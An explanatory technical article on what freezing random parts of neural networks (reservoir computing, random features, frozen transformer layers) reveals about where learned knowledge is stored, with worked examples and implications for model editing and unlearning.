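# What frozen random components reveal about where learned knowledge lives in neural networks

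## Frozen random parts and what they can show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, software draws the weights at random from a fixed distribution, which is called random initialization. Training then repeats the same steps many times. The network computes outputs for a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how wrong they are. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training software then adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

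Freezing a weight means never updating it during training. The weight still takes part in computing outputs, and gradients still pass through it to other weights. A researcher can freeze one layer or nearly everything. In reservoir computing, an old use of the idea, the whole network stays random except for a trained final layer, the readout. Random numbers drawn before training contain no information about the training data, so whatever the network learns must be in the weights that were trained. Ordinary training doesn't allow researchers to rule out any part this way, because all the parts change together. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) say this is why each part's contribution is hard to discern.

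It is easy to conclude too much from experiments with frozen random parts. An experiment may show where a network can store a piece of knowledge, where ordinary training stores it, or where an intervention can change it. These are separate questions, and answering one may leave the other two open.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (often called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron). At the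 end, an unembedding table turns each final vector into a score for every possible next token. Each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector, so the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream.

Only attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses a query matrix Q and a key matrix K to turn the vectors into queries and keys. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j sets a weight Aᵢⱼ, the share that position i draws from position j. The head then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·O·V·xⱼ to the stream at position i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j, V is the value matrix and O is the output matrix. Q and K therefore determine which positions supply information,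 while V and O determine what they supply, so a researcher can freeze one pair and train the other.

Unlike attention, the feed-forward layer processes each position independently, a distinction that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) includes in its formal description of the architecture. The layer typically expands the vector fourfold, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it again. The embedding and unembedding tables at the two ends of the network can also store information. With every block removed, they still record which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give "Obama" after "Barack" as an example.

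Because all the parts share one stream, a part with frozen weights can still behave differently as the others train. If Q and K stay at their random values, the attention pattern still varies with the text, and training can still change it by changing the vectors that Q and K receive. Dong and colleagues therefore also test a second design, in which a fixed random matrix replaces the attention pattern itself, so positions are mixed the same way for every input. People could reasonably call either design "random attention", but the second removes far more.

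### Facts, procedures and capabilities

"Knowledge" here covers at least three things. The first is arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers, which follow no rule, so a network has to memorize each one. The second is procedures, such as addition, which are rules that give right answers even on inputs the network wasn't trained on. The third is broad capabilities, such as being able to help design a virus, which draw on many facts and procedures at once.

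Facts and procedures seem to leave different traces. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced the answers of two language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, back to the training documents that most influenced them. Each factual question depended on a mostly distinct set of documents, which often contained the answer. For mathematical reasoning, a given document tended to have a similar influence across different questions of the same type, and the influential documents often demonstrated a method in formulae or code. But the boundary between facts and procedures is blurred. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) removed the directions in weight space along which the loss curves only slightly, which are associated with memorized text. As expected, this hurt factual recall, but it also hurt arithmetic,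 so a model may well do some sums by remembering parts of them.

Capabilities are the hardest of the three to locate. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish information a model observes directly in training from latent information, which is the patterns it learns across many examples, and from higher-order concepts. One of their examples of latent information is how to synthesize a toxic molecule. Because no single document contains this knowledge, it may not be stored in any single set of weights.

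### A network with two weights

A network with two layers of one weight each is the smallest in which the questions of where knowledge is stored and what training changed can have different answers. The first layer multiplies the input x by w and the second multiplies the result by a, so f(x) = a·w·x. If the task is to output 32x, any pair of weights with a·w = 32 will work.

Either layer can store the function while the other stays frozen. If w is frozen at a random starting value of 1, training moves a to 32, and if a is frozen at 7 instead, training moves w to 32/7, or about 4.6.

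Now suppose both layers are trained, starting from a = 7 and w = 1. Each step moves a in proportion to w and w in proportion to a. With small steps and equal learning rates, this keeps a² − w² constant. It starts at 48, so training ends where a² − w² = 48 and a·w = 32, which is at a = 8 and w = 4. The second layer's weight has grown by a seventh, while the first layer's has quadrupled. If training starts from a = 1 and w = 7 instead, it ends at a = 4 and w = 8. Both networks compute 7x before training and 32x after it, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish them, although one learned mostly in its first layer and the other mostly in its second. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a more general version exactly, with a vector in place of w and a separate learning rate for each layer. There too, the learning rates and the relative scale of the starting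 values determine which layer learns faster.

Finally, suppose someone wants the finished network, with a = 8 and w = 4, to output 40x. They can set either a to 10 or w to 5. Editing a works perfectly, even though little of the learning took place at that layer.

### What each intervention licenses

If a network learns a task with part X frozen from the start, the other parts are enough to hold whatever the task requires. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), transformers with only the embedding and unembedding trained reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks. The embeddings may not hold those skills when the whole network is trained, because trained parts can compensate for a frozen one, as a did when w could not move. Whether the other parts are enough also depends on the training conditions. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*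 (2024) continued training a 160-million-parameter language model with its attention heads frozen at learned rather than random values. The model could not memorize a passage verbatim when it recurred once in 50,000 examples, but at once in 10,000 it memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trainable model. A failure under freezing is harder to interpret than a success, because the frozen network has fewer weights to train and a random layer may scramble information that later layers need.

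A different experiment leaves all weights at their random values and searches only for which ones to keep. A selection that makes the network perform a task without any weight training is called a supermask. It differs from a winning ticket, which is a sparse subnetwork that still needs training, from its original starting values, to match the full network. A working supermask shows that a network can store a skill without adjusting any value, but not that the skill was present before the search, because the search uses the training data. What is learned is stored in the pattern of kept and deleted weights, at up to one bit per weight.

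*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) distinguishes two ways to reset a layer after training. Re-initialization returns the layer to its own starting values, while re-randomization gives it fresh random ones. In a small image classifier, re-randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to chance, but re-initializing did serious damage only in the first layer. The two-weight network behaves similarly. With a = 8 and w = 4, returning a to its starting value of 7 gives 28x, close to the trained network's 32x, but a fresh draw of −2 gives −8x. Training had hardly changed a, but w had adapted to that particular a. Re-initialization therefore comes closer to measuring what a layer learned, while re-randomization tests whether the rest of the network relies on the layer at all.

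If resetting part of a network destroys a skill, the network needed that part, but the part may only have carried a signal to wherever the content was stored. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that attention heads convey information about the sequence to feed-forward layers, which store the memories. If that is right, resetting the heads would make a memorized passage unrecoverable while leaving the memory intact. A harmless removal also doesn't prove that a part was unused, because other parts may make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is removed from a language model, another layer compensates.

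Retraining the network after a reset gives better evidence of where knowledge is stored than the reset alone, because knowledge that survived elsewhere should speed up recovery. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) applied this to a transformer trained on breadth-first search (BFS), a procedure for exploring a graph. Every version eventually returned to near-perfect accuracy. Recovery was fastest after a reset of the feed-forward layers, followed by V and O, then Q and K, and slowest after a reset of the whole attention block. Resetting an equal number of randomly chosen feed-forward parameters left the skill largely intact, so the number of lost weights is unlikely to explain the ordering. The paper concludes that training stored the procedure mainly in attention. Recovery speed also reflects how quickly each part can learn, which the paper addresses by showing that feed-forward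 layers learn such tasks less efficiently than attention does.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained small transformers on simple symbolic exercises, kept either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights, re-randomized the rest, and then trained the models on a new task. In one case, where the models learned to copy sequences and then to retrieve an item from a list, keeping only the attention weights beat keeping all the weights by 80 percentage points. The learned feed-forward weights evidently hindered learning the second task. This method locates only knowledge that is useful for the next task, and the part that was kept may have learned other things too.

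Successfully editing one part of a trained model shows that the part can control the output. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this does not show that the edit had to be made there or that it was the best place. The paper found that facts could be rewritten at layers other than those where a standard localization method had placed them. Swapping a part can support a stronger conclusion if the experimenter knows what the new part contains. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) built feed-forward layers to hold chosen facts, froze one inside a one-layer transformer, trained the rest, and then substituted a layer holding different facts. If the answers change to match the new facts, the transformer was retrieving facts from that layer, which was not just carrying a signal, and had not memorized them in its attention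 weights.

The remaining method, gradient masking, controls where learning happens during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest version, the mask is 1 where an example may cause learning and 0 where it may not. All weights still help compute the output, but some are in effect frozen for a masked example. In one demonstration, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, sending the learning from digits 0–4 to one half of the code and from 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5–9 but produced almost the same blurred image for every lower digit. That failure was not guaranteed, because a code learned from one set of digits alone can ordinarily reconstruct the other set quite well. Gradient masking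 therefore shows where training can be made to put knowledge, but not where unmasked training would have put it.

### Why location matters for editing and unlearning

Model editing makes a trained model state a different fact, for instance that Paris is in Italy. Under the definition in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the edited model must give the revised fact when asked and must answer questions that depend on unrelated knowledge exactly as before. That paper edits through the prompt and leaves the weights frozen, but most work on where knowledge is stored studies changes to the weights.

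Location matters to editing because a small change in the right place should disturb little else. The best case is when the location is known by design. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) edited facts by swapping a whole purpose-built feed-forward layer, and scored above 0.99 with up to 10% of the facts changed, more than 40% better than existing editing methods. The layers of an ordinary language model aren't built that way, so an editing method has to find the location or work without one.

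Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples of the knowledge to keep. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) set the demanding standard that the model should neither exhibit nor retain the forgotten knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that "unlearning" now refers to two aims: removing the effect of training data from the model and suppressing content in its outputs. They add that most methods for generative models pursue the second.

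The two differ partly in location. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to argue that changing the decoder, the part that turns internal states into words, can remove an answer from the output while the layers beneath still encode it. A little further training may then restore the answer, so researchers use relearning tests, which measure how fast the lost knowledge returns. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) adds that a revived output counts as recovery in such tests only if it distinguishes inputs that contain the supposedly forgotten feature from those that don't.

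Knowing exactly where a hazardous capability is stored may not be enough to remove it. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost a specific chemical synthesis route may reconstruct it by recombining harmless chemistry knowledge it was meant to keep.

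## Reservoir computing: random recurrent networks with a trained readout

Learned knowledge is easiest to locate in a network when training can change only one layer. In reservoir computing, which dates from about 2001, that layer is the readout. The rest of the network is recurrent, meaning its units feed their values back into one another, so its state depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

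### The echo state network, step by step

The standard version comes from Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*. A reservoir of N units has a state x, a list of N numbers. At step n it receives an input u(n) and updates its state:

x(n) = tanh(W·x(n−1) + W_in·u(n))

The input matrix W_in and the recurrent matrix W are random and frozen. The tanh function squashes each number to between −1 and 1. Most entries of W are usually zero, which encourages units to respond differently to the same input. Some versions blend each new state with the previous one, in a proportion called the leak rate. The output is a weighted sum of the state's entries, y(n) = W_out·x(n), and only W_out is trained.

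For this to work, the effect of the starting state must fade. Two copies of the reservoir that start in different states and receive the same inputs must converge, so that the state eventually depends only on the input history. Jaeger called this the echo state property. Whether a reservoir has it depends mostly on the size of the recurrent weights, which researchers usually measure by the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of W. Old inputs fade quickly when the radius is small and slowly when it is near 1. Researchers set the radius by drawing W at random and multiplying the whole matrix by one number.

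The rule people often state, "keep the spectral radius below 1", is a simplification. Jaeger proved that a reservoir has the echo state property if the largest singular value of W, which is never smaller than the spectral radius, is below 1. If the spectral radius is above 1, the property fails for any set of inputs that includes zero. For reservoirs between these two conditions there is no proof either way, though in Jaeger's experience they did have echo states. The property also depends on the inputs. A single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input settles near either 0.96 or −0.96, depending on where it started, but if its inputs always lie between 3 and 4, the starting state stops mattering.

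To fit the readout, the researcher runs the training inputs through the reservoir, discards the first steps, and collects the remaining states as the columns of a matrix X and the desired outputs as the columns of Y. Ridge regression then finds the readout that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights:

W_out = Y·Xᵀ·(X·Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. One calculation gives the best readout for those states, without backpropagation or repeated small steps. Jaeger's original method was ordinary linear regression, which is the same formula with λ = 0. The recipe has changed little since. *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability* (2026) uses a spectral radius of 0.9, a leak rate of 0.3 and a λ of 10⁻⁶, and discards the first 100 steps.

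### A reservoir with two units

Two units are enough to show the method, if we leave out tanh to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose each unit feeds back only into itself, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and both input weights are 1:

a(n) = 0.5·a(n−1) + u(n)

b(n) = −0.5·b(n−1) + u(n)

The spectral radius is 0.5. From a starting state of (0, 0), the inputs 1, 0, 2, 1 produce the states (1, 1), (0.5, −0.5), (2.25, 2.25) and (2.125, −0.125). If a had started at 8, it would be higher than in this run by 4 after one step, 2 after two, and less than 0.01 after ten.

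Suppose the task is to output the previous input. The difference a − b nearly does this. At steps 2, 3 and 4 it gives 1, 0 and 2.25, while the right answers are 1, 0 and 2. The error of 0.25 at step 4 is left over from the first input. On a long series of independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, regression gives 0.94·a − 0.94·b, which recovers 94% of the variance of the previous input. A ridge penalty with λ equal to a tenth of the number of training steps would shrink both weights to a magnitude of 0.79.

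If the task is to output the current input, regression gives 0.47·a + 0.47·b, which also recovers 94%. The reservoir goes through the same states in both cases. Only the two readout weights differ, so they hold everything the network has learned about which task it is doing.

### Liquid state machines and the 2004 forecasting result

The idea had a second, independent origin in neuroscience. Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2002), in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*, wanted to explain how generic brain circuits could process rapidly changing input without being built for a particular task. They compared such a circuit to a liquid whose ripples at any moment depend on the pebbles that fell in earlier. Their liquid state machine combines a recurrent circuit, which they simulated with spiking neurons, and a readout with no memory of its own. Several readouts can extract different information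 from the same circuit at once.

Maass and colleagues proved that liquid state machines can approximate any time-invariant function with fading memory, meaning one whose output hardly depends on the distant past of its input stream. The theorem requires that different input histories lead to different circuit states, and that the readout be flexible enough to turn those states into the target outputs. It covers a class of circuits and readouts, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular random circuit of a given size will be good enough.

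*Harnessing nonlinearity* (Jaeger and Haas, 2004) provided strong practical evidence. Its main test was predicting the Mackey–Glass series, a standard benchmark consisting of a chaotic signal generated by a simple equation. Jaeger and Haas built a reservoir of 1,000 units with 1% of the possible connections and a spectral radius of 0.8. They ran it on 3,000 steps of the signal, discarded the first 1,000, and fitted 1,000 readout weights to the rest. The network then continued the signal by feeding each output back into the reservoir. At 84 steps ahead, its typical error was 10⁻⁴·², or about 0.006% of the signal's standard deviation. This was 700 times more accurate than the best earlier technique, and a refined version was 2,400 times more accurate.

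Unlike that comparison, their second test held the number of trained parameters constant. The task was to recover symbols from a distorted radio signal. The three existing methods each had 47 trained parameters, as did the reservoir, which had 46 units and a direct connection from input to output. When there was little noise, the reservoir made about a hundred times fewer errors, and this advantage can't be explained by a larger number of trained parameters.

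### What the memory bound limits

Jaeger and Haas attributed the accuracy mainly to short-term memory, because a reservoir of N units can retain information about roughly the last N inputs. Jaeger had made this precise in 2002 with a measure called memory capacity. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, define the capacity at a delay of τ steps as

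MC(τ) = 1 − min E[(u(n−τ) − w·x(n))²] / Var(u)

where E is the average over time and the minimum is over all readout weights w. This is the share of the variance of an input τ steps ago that the best linear readout can recover. The total is the sum over all delays, and for independent inputs it cannot exceed N.

We can recombine the reservoir's units to describe its state with at most N uncorrelated signals, each with variance 1. Because past inputs are uncorrelated with one another, the shares of a signal's variance that they each explain add up to at most 1, so the total across all the signals is at most N. In the two-unit reservoir, the current and previous inputs contribute 0.94 each, the two before them contribute 0.06 each, and the whole series adds up to exactly 2.

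This bound limits what the reservoir's running state can hold, and that state changes at every step. The network's learned knowledge is in the readout weights, which remain when the input stops. Adding readouts to the same reservoir lets the network learn more tasks without increasing its memory capacity. *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) feeds a reservoir's state into pretrained transformers so that information can carry over from one pass to the next. It includes control runs with the reservoir wiped, which removes the memory of recent input but leaves every learned weight in place.

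An early experiment gives a rough idea of how much a readout can store. Jaeger trained a 400-unit reservoir to repeat the 48-note melody of "The House of the Rising Sun" by feeding its own output back to it. The same network could learn random sequences of 96 values but failed on sequences of 104, even though the readout fitted the training data perfectly. Small errors grew as the output fed back, until the network drifted from the sequence. A readout with 400 weights could fit more values than it could reliably reproduce, apparently because it needed spare weights to correct small errors.

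The division between a reservoir that supplies memory and a readout that holds learning is clean only when the output does not feed back into the reservoir. If the output is linear and returns through fixed random weights W_fb, the network running by itself follows x(n+1) = tanh((W + W_fb·W_out)·x(n)). W is still frozen, but the learned weights W_out are now part of the loop. Jaeger used this feedback to turn a 100-unit reservoir into a 20-position switch, which indicated the last of 20 channels to receive a pulse until the next pulse arrived. The reservoir's spectral radius was only 0.44, so inputs faded quickly, and the lasting memory came from the trained feedback loop.

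### Is tuning the reservoir a form of learning?

Even without feedback, researchers usually choose the spectral radius and input scale to suit the task. If that choice depends on the data, some learning happens outside the readout.

These settings can determine whether the network works at all. Jaeger's melody network succeeded with a spectral radius of 0.79, 0.91 or 0.99 but could not sustain the melody at 0.69. Jaeger's *Tutorial on Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2002) recommends matching the radius to the speed of the task and notes that this typically requires tuning by hand.

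Changing the two-unit reservoir's recurrent weights from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.9 and −0.9 increases the spectral radius but leaves the total memory capacity at 2. The current and previous inputs now contribute only 0.34 each, the two before them contribute 0.23 each, and older inputs contribute the rest. The larger radius therefore shifts memory toward older inputs without increasing the total. According to *Memory of Recurrent Networks* (2024), the total capacity of a linear reservoir equals the rank of a matrix built from the input and recurrent weights. For random weights, that rank is almost always N, the number of units. Two random linear reservoirs of the same size can therefore have equal capacity but suit very different tasks.

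Input scale has a stronger effect once tanh is included. Very small inputs keep the units in the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, so the reservoir is almost linear. Very large inputs push every unit to its limit and erase the trace of earlier inputs. Ballarin and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of tanh and inputs that are randomly positive or negative, that changing the scale alone can reduce total capacity from N to 1. But the reservoir with the most memory isn't necessarily the best, because many tasks need nonlinear mixing. In one of Jaeger's examples, a 100-unit reservoir turned a sine wave into half its seventh power with a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A linear reservoir could only have shifted and rescaled the wave.

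So tuning is a form of learning, but choosing the best of k settings can put at most log₂k bits of information about the data into the reservoir. A few bits can set the right timescale but can't store a list of facts. In *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tried 13 connection densities in a reservoir language model with 4,096 units. The validation loss ranged from 4.76 to 5.50, a large difference, but choosing the best density adds less than 4 bits to the reservoir, while the readout had 28 million trained weights.

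Researchers can go further and redesign the reservoir for a task. *Tailoring Echo State Networks for Optimal Learning* (2017) did so by adding short loops to the network. The more of these design choices depend on the data, the weaker the claim that everything learned is in the readout. A supermask is the extreme case, because it uses the data to choose whether to keep or remove each random weight.

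### Frozen layers inside transformers

In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to transformers by placing frozen random layers between trained ones. Each trained layer can adapt to the random layer below it, so learning is no longer confined to the end of the network.

Their German-to-English translation results separate the effect of extra depth from the effect of extra training. With six trained layers in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, the model scored 34.52 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation. Adding two frozen layers raised the score to 34.80, while adding two trained layers raised it only to 34.59. The random layers were at least as useful as trained ones here, though the differences are small. On a larger English-to-German dataset, using frozen feed-forward layers for four of an encoder's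 24 layers cut the time to reach its best score from 17.6 hours to 12.6 and slightly raised that score.

Shen and colleagues concluded that any attention should be learned, because frozen feed-forward layers seemed to work better than frozen layers that included attention. The advantage was clear in training time but not in final quality. In the 24-layer encoder, frozen layers with attention scored 25.11 and those without scored 24.93, so the comparison is weak evidence about where translation skill is stored.

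Their probing experiment matters more for localization. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a sentence from a layer's output. In a 12-layer language model with some layers frozen, a probe of the fifth layer identified the sentence's top-level grammatical structure 69% of the time, compared with 45% at the same depth in a fully trained model. The fifth layer was itself frozen, so its weights had learned nothing. Trained layers below it must have supplied the information, which it passed on in a form that was easier to decode. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available at a layer, but the knowledge that produced it may be stored elsewhere.

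Later work on forecasting returned to training only the readout. In *Frozen in Time* (2025), a transformer with every encoder layer frozen and only its prediction head trained could match the fully trained version, and it did slightly better on two datasets. This may be as much because the datasets needed little learned processing as because random layers are powerful.

### Reservoirs as language models

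Language is a harder test, because the useful context varies from word to word. *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (Köster and Uchida, 2025) compared three models trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare from the previous 32. They were a transformer, an ordinary reservoir and a reservoir with an attention-based readout, in which a small trained network recalculates the readout weights at every step. All three had about 15,000 to 155,000 trained parameters. The best test losses were 1.67 for the transformer, 2.01 for the ordinary reservoir and 1.73 for the one with the attention-based readout. Assigning equal probability to all 59 possible characters would give a loss of 4.08.

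The attention-based readout closed about four-fifths of the gap, and its largest model had only 160 reservoir units, compared with 2,600 in the largest ordinary model. The ordinary reservoir was apparently limited more by how little its readout could do with the state than by how much the state contained. The transformer was a weak baseline, since its vectors had only 16 numbers each. The reservoirs were also much faster in the paper's timings, but these left out the time needed to run the reservoir itself, on the assumption that special hardware would make it negligible.

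Ueda and colleagues trained models at a larger scale, with one pass through about 100 million words. Besides the loss, they measured grammatical knowledge with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model scores a point when it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They compared reservoirs with a GPT-2-style transformer and with an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal weights are all trained.

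| Model | Trained parameters (millions) | Validation loss per token | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, 4,096 units | 28 | 4.79 | 57.9% |
| Reservoir, 32,768 units | 43 | 4.63 | 60.0% |
| Reservoir, 65,536 units | 59 | 4.69 | 60.5% |
| GPT-2 design, trained on the same text | 124 | 4.80 | 58.7% |
| LSTM, 512 units | 54 | 4.12 | 67.8% |

The larger reservoirs beat the transformer on both measures with fewer than half as many trained parameters, probably because the transformer learned poorly from so little text. OpenAI's GPT-2, which has the same design but had far more training, scored 82.2%.

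The LSTM is a better comparison for judging how much freezing hurts performance, because it is also recurrent and had about as many trained parameters as the largest reservoir, but some of them were in its internal connections. With 512 units, it scored 7 points higher on BLiMP than a reservoir with 65,536. The LSTM also has trained gates that control what each unit keeps, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of freezing alone. But making the reservoir 64 times larger, from 1,024 units to 65,536, raised its BLiMP score by only about 4 points. A readout can only combine the features that the random network provides, and adding more of them was a poor substitute for learning which ones to compute.

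## Random-feature models: what fixed random layers can and cannot learn

A network simpler than a reservoir, with no recurrence, allows exact statements about what a frozen random layer can contribute. In a random-feature model, an input x of d numbers passes once through a frozen random layer of N units, and a trained readout combines the results:

f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N·σ(w_N·x + b_N)

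Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weight vectors wᵢ and offsets bᵢ are random and frozen, and each σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) is a random feature. Training changes only the readout weights aᵢ. f is linear in these weights, so ridge regression again finds their best values in one calculation.

### Random Fourier features

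Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) used this design to speed up kernel methods. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method makes each prediction from a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples. Training usually requires computing the similarity of every pair of training examples, which is very slow when there are hundreds of thousands of examples.

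Rahimi and Recht's method applies to kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2). By a classical result, Bochner's theorem, such a kernel (if scaled to equal 1 when x = y) is the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over some probability distribution of frequency vectors ω. For the Gaussian kernel, that distribution is the standard normal. The cosine of a difference also splits into a part for x and a part for y:

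cos(ω·(x − y)) = cos(ω·x)·cos(ω·y) + sin(ω·x)·sin(ω·y)

So Rahimi and Recht draw D frequencies at random and replace each input with the vector

z(x) = (1/√D)·[cos(ω₁·x), …, cos(ω_D·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, sin(ω_D·x)]

The inner product z(x)·z(y) is then the mean of cos(ωⱼ·(x − y)) over the D draws, and its expected value is k(x, y). For a given pair of inputs, the probability that the inner product differs from k(x, y) by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−D·ε²/2).

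For example, if two inputs are single numbers one unit apart, the Gaussian kernel gives exp(−1/2), or 0.61. If the first four frequencies are 0.3, −1.1, 0.8 and 1.9, their cosines are 0.96, 0.45, 0.70 and −0.32, which average to an estimate of 0.45. With 1,000 frequencies, the typical error falls to about 0.014.

A linear readout of z(x) therefore approximates the kernel method with much less computation. On census data with 18,000 examples, 500 frequencies gave a 5% error after 36 seconds, compared with 9% after 13 minutes for an exact kernel method. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, 5,000 frequencies gave an 11.6% error, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. A second kind of random feature, which records the cell of a randomly shifted grid that each input falls in, also reached 2.2%, and took 25 minutes instead of the exact method's 44 hours. According to Rahimi and Recht,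 doing well on some datasets requires memorizing many individual examples, and grid cells help by keeping nearby inputs together. The best type of random feature depends on the task, as the best reservoir settings do.

### Why a perfect fit proves little

Suppose there are n training examples and N random features. Let Φ be the matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. To fit the data exactly, the readout weights a must satisfy Φ·a = y, where y lists the n desired outputs. If N = n and Φ is invertible, the solution is a = Φ⁻¹·y. Φ is invertible with probability 1 when the inputs are distinct and the features have the form cos(ω·x + b), with normally distributed ω and uniformly random b. With more than n such features, an exact fit still exists but is no longer unique.

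This argument holds for any desired outputs, so the readout would perfectly reproduce even the results of coin flips. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that a network's hidden layer learned anything, even if training could change that layer.

Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) proves that wide enough random ReLU layers can make entire classes of inputs separable by a linear readout, including inputs that were not in the training set. The width required depends on the geometry of the classes. The number of random features a task needs is therefore what matters, and for some simple tasks it is enormous.

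### How many features a target needs

The difficulty appears even when the target and features are linear. Suppose the target is w*·x, where w* has length 1. A single trained unit could represent it exactly. With fixed random features wᵢ·x, any readout computes v·x, where v is a linear combination of the random vectors wᵢ, so it can match only the part of w* that lies in their span. With 1,000 input dimensions and 500 features, that part has on average half of w*'s squared length. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that with at most half as many features as input dimensions, the squared error is almost certain to be at least 1/4, whatever the readout.

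Their main theorem concerns a target that is one ReLU unit, max(0, w*·x + b*). It has these conditions:

- The inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions.
- The target's weight vector has length d³, and its offset b* is a particular number no larger in size than 6d⁴ + 1.
- The features are functions of a random linear transformation of x. They can be whole random networks of any depth, as long as their outputs are not exponentially large in d.

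If the squared error is at most 1/50, then with high probability

N · max|aᵢ| ≥ exp(c·d) / (200·d⁴)

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest readout weight must therefore grow exponentially with d. A companion theorem drops the requirement of a random linear transformation and covers features from any fixed distribution, but it guarantees failure only for at least one w*, not for all of them.

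In their proof, Yehudai and Shamir add up about 6d² ReLU units that share a direction to make a wave, a function that rises and falls repeatedly along that direction. High-dimensional space has so many nearly perpendicular directions that a wave along a random one has almost no correlation with any function fixed in advance. Random features are fixed in advance, so they can't approximate the wave without exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. If they could approximate every ReLU unit in the wave without either, they could also approximate the sum. At least one of the ReLU units must therefore require exponentially many features or exponentially large weights.

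The required accuracy is very high. With d = 100, the target's input w*·x has a standard deviation of a million, while a squared error of 1/50 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.14. The theorem rules out a close approximation of a very steep unit, but a rough one may be much easier. Even so, gradient-based methods can learn single ReLU units efficiently, so random features can't fully explain why neural networks learn.

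Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, give a finer-grained limit for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of features is well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), a random-feature model does about as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ, even with unlimited data. Between d and d² features, it can learn only the linear part of the target. Between d² and d³, it can also learn the quadratic part. The error therefore falls in steps when plotted against the number of features on a logarithmic scale.

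With d = 1,000 inputs, one example of a quadratic target is the sum of the squares of the first 500 minus the sum of the squares of the other 500. This function has no linear part, so a model with far fewer than d², or one million, random features should do no better than always guessing the average. Even 30,000 features, or 30 per input, would be nearly useless. The theorem gives the scale rather than an exact threshold. The scale is d² because a general quadratic in 1,000 variables has about 500,000 second-degree coefficients. The target needs only 1,000 of them, but the random features are not tailored to those 1,000 and must cover the rest too. In simulations with 20 to 100 inputs, Ghorbani and colleagues found that random features did not appear to learn this kind of quadratic.

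If the hidden weights suit the target, on the order of d units are enough, because a few units connected to a single input can approximate its square. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this idea on a cubic target that was likewise a sum over separate inputs. They connected each hidden unit to one randomly chosen input, froze those weights, trained only the readout, and got errors well below those of the trivial guess. The hidden weights were random and untrained, but the researchers had used their knowledge of the target to choose the distribution, so the hidden layer contained some information about the task before training began.

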